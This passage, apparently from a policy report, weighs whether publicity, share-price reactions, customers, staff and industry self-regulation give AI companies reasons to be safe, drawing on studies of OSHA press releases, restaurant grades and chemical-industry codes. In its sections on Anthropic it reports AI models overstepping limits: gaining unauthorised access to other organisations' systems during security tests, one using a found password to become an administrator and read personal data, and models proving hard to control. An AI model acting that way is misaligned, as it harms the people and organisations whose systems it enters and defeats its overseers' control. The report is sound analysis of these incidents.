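A release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection at facilities within 10 kilometres where unions were strong, but made no difference where they were weak. The same pattern appeared when he separated states by whether they had "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting employees refuse to pay dues even if a union contract covers them. A release led to 1.69 fewer violations in states without these laws and no detectable change in states with them. These averages include workplaces without a union,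 whose employers may have improved conditions to avoid getting one.

This is the most important finding for anyone hoping to use publicity, but it is also one of the less certain. Chance decided which facilities fell just above the cutoff, but not where unions were strong. States with right-to-work laws also tend to have other policies that favour employers, and any of these could explain the difference. The draft and the final version found the same pattern, but the draft put the effect in strongly unionised areas at 3.9 fewer violations, more than twice the final figure. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) adds that facilities in strongly unionised areas had fewer injuries, but the estimates in Johnson's appendix are too imprecise to show this.

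Employers may also have used the releases to learn what OSHA was looking for. If so, the violations described in the releases should have fallen more than others. In the draft, Johnson found that other violations fell slightly more, and took this as evidence against learning. In the published version, both kinds fell by 0.22 per inspection. But the violations described in the releases were rarer to begin with, so they fell by about 25 per cent and the others by 15 per cent. Some employers were therefore probably learning from the releases. David Michaels, who headed OSHA from 2009 to 2017, told Safety+Health that some employers may simply have wanted to avoid an inspection.

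Customers sometimes respond too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its safety violations. Johnson, quoted in the same account, said company lawyers reported that their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine.

These effects depended on newspapers covering the press releases, which small local papers were more likely to do than large ones. Where the main newspaper served few postal areas, a release led to 1.29 fewer violations per inspection, compared with 0.42 fewer where it served many. The American Economic Association points out that the decline of unions and local newspapers could make such releases less effective.

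### The dispute over restaurant grades

For years the best-known evidence for publishing grades came from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent. Restaurants with an A began to earn about 5 per cent more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had previously made no difference to revenue. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent, which was crucial because better scores alone could have meant that inspectors had become more lenient.

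To estimate the effect on health, Jin and Leslie compared the change in food-borne illness in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. They also compared food-borne illness with other digestive disorders, which grades should not affect. The method works only if, without grades, Los Angeles would have followed the same trend as the rest of the state.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that people had cited the illness result in 61 per cent of the policy debates they identified. Nobody had re-examined the result in nearly 15 years, and the three researchers did so only because they were planning a trial of grades in Seattle and wanted to know how large an effect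 to expect.

They extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and collected separate data on illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. Just before Jin and Leslie's data began, Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. Contaminated eggs from a single large ranch seem to have been the main cause. Illness then fell across the region as egg producers adopted stricter practices. Northern California had no such outbreak, so Los Angeles improved relative to the rest of the state for a reason that probably had nothing to do with grades.

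Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades, but its salmonella cases fell just as far:

| Year | Los Angeles, cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's model to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The model estimated a 24 to 27 per cent reduction in hospital admissions, the same as for Los Angeles, although none of them had changed its rules.

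Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in the original study's model. Across California, hospital admissions for food-borne illness were falling while admissions for other digestive disorders were rising. The model accounted for this difference in Los Angeles but not elsewhere, which exaggerated the effect of grades. Correcting the flaw in the original data cut the estimated effect by a third to a half. When they also added campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out, no clear effect remained.

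Jin and Leslie (2019) published a reply under the same title. They stood by their finding of a fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have produced benefits beyond Los Angeles.

In a rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) explained why this was unlikely. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, which is too large an area for dining across county lines to explain the pattern. Benefits from the grades should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread slowly, because inspectors visited each of its 20,000 or so restaurants only once or twice a year. Yet in the model, the full effect appears throughout the region within three months. Illness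 had also been falling since 1994, long before any restaurant displayed a grade. These facts make the outbreak a much better explanation than the grades.

Jin and Leslie accepted that the corrected model was more trustworthy. Both sides agreed that it was hard to separate the effect of the grades from the effects of the media attention, political pressure and training that came with them.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by 2003. But Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital data to show that inspectors weren't just grading more leniently. Without those data, their study is good evidence that customers notice grades and that restaurants want better ones, but not that food became safer.

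### A randomised trial of grades

The trial in King County, which includes Seattle, avoided many of these problems. The county had decided to grade every restaurant in 2017 but could not start everywhere at once. In *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020) divided the county into four regions with similar histories of food-borne illness and randomized the order in which the regions received grades. At each stage, the researchers could compare regions that had grades with regions still waiting for them.

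The grades had no appreciable effect on illness or hospital admissions. The trial had an 85 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent fall in illness, so a smaller benefit could have gone undetected. But a separate team, trained by the Food and Drug Administration, observed kitchens for 18 months without grading them and saw no appreciable improvement in how staff handled food.

Official inspectors may have become less willing to record critical violations, even where practices had not changed. If so, anyone who judged the policy by inspection results would have thought it was working. More people may also have reported suspected food poisoning, which would at least help the county find outbreaks.

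Evidence from New York City suggests the opposite. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that 35 per cent more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. But New York did not randomise its grades, so a change in the food supply could have misled researchers there, as it did in Los Angeles. More lenient inspectors could also explain some of the extra As.

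Johnson's results are also based mainly on violations that inspectors recorded, but they are less open to this doubt. An OSHA inspector had no obvious reason to be more lenient with a factory because a neighbour's fine was $41,000 rather than $39,000.

### Staying silent and avoiding hard cases

When disclosure is voluntary, one might expect nearly everyone to disclose. Restaurants with an A have a reason to post it. Customers will then assume that a restaurant without a posted grade has a B or worse, which gives B restaurants a reason to post theirs too. By the same logic, only restaurants with the worst grade should choose not to post it.

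It didn't work this way in Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced voluntary grades in 2011. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that restaurants had their grade posted online after only 58 per cent of inspections. Restaurants with poor grades generally posted less often, as expected, but the best A restaurants also posted less often than weaker A restaurants, so customers could not safely treat silence as a bad sign. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants stayed silent to show that they had nothing to prove, while weaker As and better Bs posted their grades to stand out.

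Firms can also improve their results by avoiding difficult cases. Imagine a surgeon who operates on 80 patients with a 1 per cent risk of death and 20 with a 10 per cent risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sickest patients, the death rate falls to 1 per cent even though the surgeon is no more skilled, and the patients who most need the operation may not get it. Published death rates can allow for how sick patients are, but a surgeon who sees that a patient is sicker than the records suggest can still look better by refusing to operate. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study of heart-surgery report cards by Dranove and three co-authors, who concluded that the cards left society worse off because hospitals became more selective about patients.

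The other research that Ho and colleagues cite has mixed results. Report cards made patients only very slightly more likely to choose better-rated nursing homes. School grades affected house prices at first, but the grades fluctuated so much from year to year that buyers responded to them less over time.

### Old records, new readers

Publicity can also work without revealing anything new. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial reform law, required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports, although those records were already publicly available elsewhere. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC.

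Safety citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent at the mines covered by the rule, relative to other mines. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, notes that the covered mines had 151 owners. The study counted citations per hour of inspection, so shorter visits do not explain the fall in citations. Labour productivity also fell, which makes it more likely that the mines changed how they worked, since paperwork changes alone should not reduce output per worker.

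Owners that report to the SEC differ from those that don't, so the result depends on assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. A similar assumption failed in Los Angeles. It is also unclear who pressured the mines. Investors may have, since an earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that share prices dipped when owners disclosed the most serious safety orders. Executives may also have disliked seeing injuries listed in their own financial reports.

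Disclosure may also have improved drinking water. Johnson's draft cites a 2008 study by Bennear and Olmstead as one of those in which publishing information about quality led suppliers to improve it.

### How AI compares

OSHA's inspectors could point to a missing guardrail and to the written standard that required one. Some duties of AI companies are nearly as easy to check. Under California's SB 53, for instance, a regulator can establish whether a company published a safety framework or reported a serious incident on time. Judging whether the company tested its model well enough is much harder. A company that wants a good record could run only the tests its model is likely to pass, like a surgeon who accepts only patients likely to do well.

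It would also be hard to tell whether publicity had made AI safer. Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, and a single outbreak was enough to mislead researchers. AI disasters will probably be far rarer than food poisoning. Researchers could count procedural violations instead, but the King County trial shows that official records can improve even if practice does not.

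OSHA also spared newspapers the cost of investigating, because an inspector had visited the site and the agency had set a fine before each release went out. In the media models, publicity fails if accurate information is too rare or too expensive, and an official finding helps with both problems. Regulators in California and the European Union could publish similar findings about AI companies, but so far the public has learned of some of the most serious incidents from the companies themselves. Private scorecards of AI companies involve no inspectors or fines, so OSHA's results are weak evidence of how well the scorecards work.

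The effect of publicity also depends on how many companies it reaches. A press release was worth 210 inspections because it influenced workplaces where OSHA would carry out about 311. If a regulator publicised a violation by one leading AI developer, and each of five rivals responded in the same proportion, Johnson's arithmetic would make the release worth 5 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or about three inspections. Three inspections of leading AI developers could still prevent a lot of harm, but publicity would lose most of its advantage as a way to reach firms that inspectors don't have time to visit. The leading developers also watch one another closely, so they might learn little from a press release. The many smaller companies that build products on their models are more like the employers in Johnson's study.

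Skilled AI engineers have some bargaining power even without a union, because they are hard to replace. Johnson mentions Google as a company whose workers use social media to publicise bad practices. But the factory workers in his study had their own safety to protect, and restaurant customers had their own health. Much of the harm from AI may fall on strangers, so engineers would have to risk their jobs, or give up well-paid ones, for other people's benefit. The mining case is a more encouraging comparison, because safety improved once the records appeared in reports written for investors, who faced no danger underground.

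## Market evidence: how investors, customers and staff respond to bad conduct

Mines became safer after their owners had to include safety records in reports for investors, but that study doesn't clearly show who put pressure on the owners. Share prices show more directly how investors, one possible source of that pressure, respond to misconduct. When the news breaks, investors estimate what it will cost the company, and the price moves as they buy and sell. If the company's market value falls by much more than the fine, investors probably expect other losses too, such as customers leaving.

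### How an event study separates the fine from the damage to reputation

An event study measures how far a share price moves, beyond the market's own movement, when news breaks. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the usual steps. The researcher uses past prices to estimate how the share normally moves with its industry and the wider market, and from this predicts its return on the day of the news. The gap between the actual and the predicted return is called the abnormal return:

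abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share tends to follow the market, and α is its average daily change when the market is flat.

Suppose a bank is worth £10 billion, with α = 0 and β = 1.2. A regulator announces that the bank has mis-sold pensions, fines it £15 million and orders it to pay £10 million in compensation. That day the market falls 1 per cent and the bank's shares fall 3.2 per cent.

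| Step | Share of the bank's value | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fall | 3.2% | £320 million |
| Fall predicted from the market | 1.2% | £120 million |
| Abnormal fall | 2.0% | £200 million |
| Fine | 0.15% | £15 million |
| Compensation | 0.10% | £10 million |
| Remaining loss, attributed to reputation | 1.75% | £175 million |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the costs the researcher can identify. It may reflect customers who will leave or lenders who will charge more. But it could also reflect lawsuits nobody has filed yet, or profits the bank will lose because it has to stop mis-selling. A convincing study has to rule out the last two explanations.

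### Fines on British financial firms

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) studied how investors respond to misconduct in Britain. Britain was an unusually good setting because investors learned about the misconduct and its legal cost from a single announcement. Between 2001 and January 2011, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally disclosed nothing until they had finished an investigation and decided the penalty, and shareholder lawsuits were almost unknown. In the United States, news of misconduct typically comes out over several years, as regulators open an investigation, announce their findings and set a penalty, and as shareholders sue.

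Armour and colleagues started with 341 press statements, 83 of which concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They kept 40 of those 83, dropping 28 where the news had come out earlier, 7 where the regulator did not state the compensation, 3 where the company had changed owners and 5 where other news about the company appeared at the same time.

In 26 of these cases, the misconduct harmed customers or investors. In December 2002, for example, the regulator fined Abbey Life, a subsidiary of Lloyds, £1 million for mis-selling mortgage endowment policies, and compensation came to £140 million. The other 14 cases involved harm to outsiders. Also in December 2002, the regulator fined Royal Bank of Scotland £750,000 for breaking anti-money-laundering rules, which exist to protect the public rather than the bank's customers.

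For each company, Armour and colleagues estimated the normal relationship with the market from 260 days of earlier prices. They then added up the abnormal returns over three days, from the day before the announcement to the day after. The average results, as percentages of company value, were:

| Who was harmed | Abnormal return | Fine | Compensation | Change attributed to reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
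| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| Outsiders (14 cases) | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | +0.43 |
| All 40 cases | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |

Across all the cases, the loss attributed to reputation was about nine times the average fine ("nearly nine times the size of fines" in the 2017 journal version) and about five times the fine and compensation together. The loss came entirely from cases where customers or investors were harmed. Companies that harmed outsiders paid larger fines relative to their size, but their shares did not fall.

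Lost profits from the forbidden activity do not seem to explain the result. Armour and colleagues found no difference in the loss between misconduct that clearly made money, such as mis-selling, and failings that did not, such as poor protection of customers' data. Larger fines did not go with larger losses of reputation either.

The finding about outsiders is less certain than the table suggests, because it comes from 14 cases that vary so widely that a true loss of about 1.5 per cent would not be surprising. But the difference between the two groups is statistically significant, and it persisted when Armour and colleagues restored most of the cases they had dropped. In that sample of 80, shares fell by an average of 1.3 per cent when customers or investors were harmed and did not fall when outsiders were harmed.

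The nine-to-one ratio is also a poor guide for a large AI company. The 40 firms ranged in value from £1.4 million to £108 billion, and each counted equally in the average. Larger firms tended to lose a smaller share of their value, perhaps because investors already knew more about them, but this pattern depended on how Armour and colleagues treated an outlier.

### Why harm to outsiders costs less

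The result makes sense if reputation affects a company through the people who deal with it. A customer who reads that their bank mis-sold pensions learns that it might treat them badly too, and may leave or demand better terms. Investors who find out that a company delayed bad news will want a higher return before giving it more money. But if a bank fails to check for money launderers, its customers have little reason to leave, because their savings are as safe as before.

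Harm to outsiders could still damage a company's trade if customers leave, either because they care about the people harmed or because they take the harm as a sign that the company is careless in general. Neither effect was large enough to show up in the 14 British finance cases. But half of those cases were failures to report transactions properly, which are unlikely to make people change banks, so they are weak evidence of how customers would react if a company had killed somebody.

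Pollution is a better test because its victims are easier to picture. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but by about as much as their legal penalties, which left little of the loss to attribute to reputation. Larger penalties came with larger losses. According to Mirova's summary, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, measured two-day abnormal returns around the first press report and had documented fines for 148 of the cases.

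*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with more recent data. Share prices fell less, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant on average. Companies that harm outsiders therefore pay mainly because the law makes them. These results are averages, so an individual polluter could still lose customers in a notorious case.

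Fraud against investors is at the other extreme. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied companies caught publishing false accounts. Shares in such a company are overpriced before the fraud comes out, so the study separated the part of the fall that only corrected the price from the other losses. About two-thirds of the lost value was damage to reputation, roughly 9% was legal penalties and the rest was the correction. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

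Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between, and the evidence is weaker. Listed firms lose on average about 0.9 per cent of their value around news of an incident, and data breaches, which can expose customers' information, cause the largest losses. But share prices become more volatile around such news, and different firms' shares move together. In tests that account for both, the average loss is not distinguishable from chance.

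Most of this research finds that harming customers or investors is costly for a company, while harming outsiders costs it little beyond the legal penalty. Researchers disagree more about the size of the loss. Haslem, Hutton and Smith studied a large sample of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses than earlier work had. Armour and colleagues mention this study and suggest that its sample may have included less serious cases.

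It is also hard to tell from share prices how long the damage lasts. In the British cases where customers or investors suffered, share prices had not recovered ten days after the announcement. But a share price reflects all the future losses investors expect, so it drops at once whether they expect customers to stay away for six months or ten years. If it stays down, investors have not changed their minds, but customers may still come back sooner than investors predicted.

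None of these studies measured whether the companies behaved better afterwards. An event study estimates how much market value a company loses when its misconduct becomes public, but the company may decide that the misconduct is worth that loss. Johnson's records of workplace violations are better evidence of how companies behave.

### Share prices after AI incidents

Song, Deng and Wang applied the method to AI in *Are companies better off with AI?* (2024), an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies lost value, small companies lost proportionately more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than older ones. Inaccurate output caused the largest losses, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures, in that order.

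This order roughly fits the pattern in finance. An inaccurate service is useless to the customer who pays for it, while an unfair one may harm a job applicant or borrower who never chose it. The fit is loose because a safety failure can injure a customer or a passer-by. Most of the companies also differ from developers of frontier models, because they can often replace a faulty model and keep their main business.

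*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21 per cent at five American firms, more than twelve times the average loss in the British cases. Five firms are far too few to support that figure, because a single extreme loss could account for most of it. For example, four losses of 2 per cent and one of 97 per cent would give the same average.

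There is hardly any share-price evidence for the leading AI developers. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and it is too soon to conclude much from events such as those of 24 November. That day, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many staff at the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Anthropic's shares fell sharply before the market opened that morning, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). By midday they had fallen as low as $76, nearly 12 per cent below the previous close, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026).

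It is tempting to treat that fall as the price of unsafe AI, but Inquisitr added that the cause was not immediately clear. A normal event study would need months of earlier prices to estimate β, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only a few days. The answer would therefore depend on the comparison. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, gives figures from early in the day:

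| Comparison | Its fall | Anthropic's fall | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | 1.6% | 9% | 7.4 points |
| CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing power | 8% | 9% | 1 point |

The smaller number may understate the effect. If the Axios report made investors doubt the whole AI boom, it would have hurt CoreWeave and Nebius too, and subtracting their fall would remove part of the effect. Johannesson and colleagues raise this problem of spillovers about AI news.

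Even a clean estimate would be hard to interpret. Investors who read the report could have worried that Anthropic would release something dangerous, or that it would withhold its best models and earn less. In the second case, investors would have been punishing caution.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The risk section is more than 90 pages long, and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator,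 changed settings and accessed an individual's personal information.

Anthropic's prospectus lists reputation as a business risk, and the main example is the company's dispute with the Pentagon rather than an accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists the reputation of chief executive Dario Amodei among the risks that stood out.

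A company may list risks in its prospectus without taking them all seriously. Its lawyers have good reason to include everything, because shareholders who lose money will find it harder to sue over a danger they had read about. Still, false or misleading statements in a prospectus can be costly, so it is a somewhat better guide to what a company believes than a blog post. The State of AI similarly argues that talking about extinction used to help Anthropic's brand with little risk, but that a risk factor carries legal liability.

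Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else. That is roughly what one should expect of a prospectus, which is written for people who might buy the shares. Harm to a stranger matters to them if it leads to a lawsuit, a new regulation or a lost customer. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* likewise called rogue AI a real investment risk, listing legal liability, tighter regulation, security costs, slower deployment and damage to business customers' trust. Any harm that leads to none of these would not lower the share price, however serious it was.

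Investors also have incentives that work against safety. Anthropic acknowledged, as Mills points out, that its success depends on having the best models and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company downplayed the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would sound as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, Anthropic's management believed that potential shareholders would see such sacrifices as a drawback.

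Shareholders have limited means of getting what they want. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the directors must balance profit against the company's stated public benefit. Unhappy investors can still sell, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing shares and reduces the value of shares that staff own. But Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand, so Anthropic does not need new money urgently. Its computing commitments, which Mills puts at $750 billion, probably put more pressure on the company, and they push it to sell more.

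### What customers reward

Business customers worry about how AI behaves, at least when it could harm them. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites the analyst firm's survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026. In that survey, 55 per cent of organisations named reliability problems, including made-up answers, as a leading obstacle to adopting AI, and 53 per cent named privacy and security. A developer that wants to win these customers has good reason to make its models accurate and protect customers' data, but much less reason to spend money on preventing a stranger from using the model to attack a hospital.

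Choice experiments measure what buyers would pay to avoid a risk better than questions about their worries do. Researchers might offer people one AI system for $20 a month and another, identical except that outside experts have tested it, for $23. They could then vary the price of the tested system until half the respondents refuse it, which would show how much the typical respondent values the testing. They could also compare tests that protect the user with tests that protect everybody else. The share-price studies suggest that people would pay less to protect others. Respondents would probably still overstate what they would pay, because they can choose the more responsible option in a survey without spending any money.

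Real purchases are better evidence. The most prominent customer to abandon an AI developer over its conduct is the United States government, which left because the developer was too restrictive. According to Nolan, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

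The courts have had to decide, in part, whether this was about safety or politics. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Either way, the government, a powerful customer, penalised Anthropic for keeping a restriction on the use of its models.

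Some consumers moved in the opposite direction. When OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart. This is weak evidence of demand for safer AI. The new users may have objected to surveillance, the administration or OpenAI, and others had probably just seen Claude in the news. The dispute was also about what a government may do with a model, not how thoroughly the developer had tested it. An app chart reflects recent downloads, so it does not show how many people stopped using ChatGPT or were still using Claude a few months later. Politics seems a more likely explanation for the rise, though for many users an objection to autonomous weapons would have been both political and a matter of safety.

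According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. The company had kept growing despite the federal ban and its disclosure in July that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing, although nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without them.

Mowshowitz considers 45 per cent disappointing for Anthropic. He attributes it to people disliking several of its recent models, an impressive rival model from OpenAI, and data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model, and thinks a seasonal dip may also have contributed. These are one commentator's judgements, but they all concern what customers get for their money rather than harm to outsiders.

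### What staff can do

Unlike customers, staff can object to harm they will not suffer. They may also see what happens inside a company before it releases a product. In the workplace-safety research, publicity worked only where unions were strong, which raises the question of whether AI staff have similar power over their employers.

AI engineers are hard to replace, so staff can put strong pressure on a company by threatening to leave. Losing an experienced research team may set the company back by months, and a rival may hire the team. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed an open letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and he was back within days. But the employees wanted to restore an executive, not to make the company safer, and they had near-unanimous support and job offers from Microsoft. A dispute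 over whether to release a model would probably divide the staff, and an employer would be unlikely to offer jobs to all the objectors.

A reputation for safety can also attract staff. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a researcher called Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". The State of AI, drawing on his Wall Street Journal interview, says he had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety. He thought its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

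The reputation helped Anthropic recruit him, and he left when he decided that the company was not careful enough. That is how a reputational incentive should work. But one departure is a small penalty for a company of Anthropic's size, and this one got more publicity than most because lawyers were already preparing to sell the company's shares. Leaving also harms safety, because the people most likely to resign on principle are those who would have argued for caution, and their replacements may be less worried.

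Staff who stay can talk to journalists. For the Axios report of November 2026, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her the companies' strongest unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, or felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

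OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. The delay is the most concrete of these because Anthropic gave up time, while the other statements were about what the companies might do. But the delay happened before the report appeared, and Mills gives no evidence that staff pressure caused it.

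The sources are also not a random sample of staff, since alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Still, if employees with direct knowledge of the models felt that executives were ignoring them, their bargaining power had not been enough to settle the matter internally.

One reason may be that many AI employees own shares in their company and could lose a lot of money if it halted releases. An engineer who resigns in protest may also find that the other companies offering similar work are in the same race. Some people may even stay because they worry about rivals and think a company with cautious staff is the least bad one to have in the lead.

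Formal voting rights do not clearly help either, because employees could use them to help remove a safeguard as well as to defend one. Anthropic has created a special class of shares for employees, who can vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

AI researchers may not remain scarce. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. As models become able to do more of this work, a company loses less when a researcher quits.

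## Industry self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

Competitors can also put pressure on a careless company if its failures hurt them too. This happens when outsiders judge every company in an industry by the worst one. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the standing of chemical companies everywhere. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. The industry's own polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

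Nuclear power had a similar problem after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. One utility's chief executive told the others that each company with a reactor licence was "a hostage of every other licensee", as Taylor and Wolak (2012) recount in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*.

Companies in this position want their rivals to be careful, but each has a reason to free-ride, enjoying a good reputation that the others pay for. Suppose an accident at any company costs the industry $1 billion in lost business, shared equally. A $2 million precaution that lowers one company's risk of an accident by one percentage point saves the industry $10 million on average. In an industry of 180 companies, the one that pays for the precaution gets back about $56,000. With 26 companies it gets back about $385,000, and with four it gets back $2.5 million, which is more than the precaution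 costs. This example ignores the direct cost of an accident to the company that has it. In all but the smallest industries, somebody has to make companies pay for precautions that mainly benefit their rivals.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. All of its roughly 180 members had to take part. They agreed to ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 practices on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies.

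The codes required companies to have certain procedures but didn't require specific results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so for breaking the codes.

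These rules allowed two kinds of free-riding. Careless companies could join to look careful, and members could sign the codes and then do little. After an accident, a company could also cite its membership as evidence that it had not been negligent.

King and Lenox tested whether members polluted less by using the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. Then they predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

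Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly after joining. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and progress sped up after 1990. But members improved no faster than they had before the programme, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it.

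The slower progress of members doesn't prove that joining made them worse. Companies may have joined because they were already finding it hard to clean up. King and Lenox compared companies before and after joining or leaving and found no significant effect, though few companies did either.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem by looking for reasons for a company to join Responsible Care that were unrelated to the factory they were studying. For example, if regulators pressed Dow Chemical to clean up a factory in New Jersey, joining would cost Dow less, because it would have to do some of the work anyway. The pressure would have no direct effect on Dow's factory in Louisiana. The economists could then compare factories like the one in Louisiana with similar factories whose owners had less reason to join.

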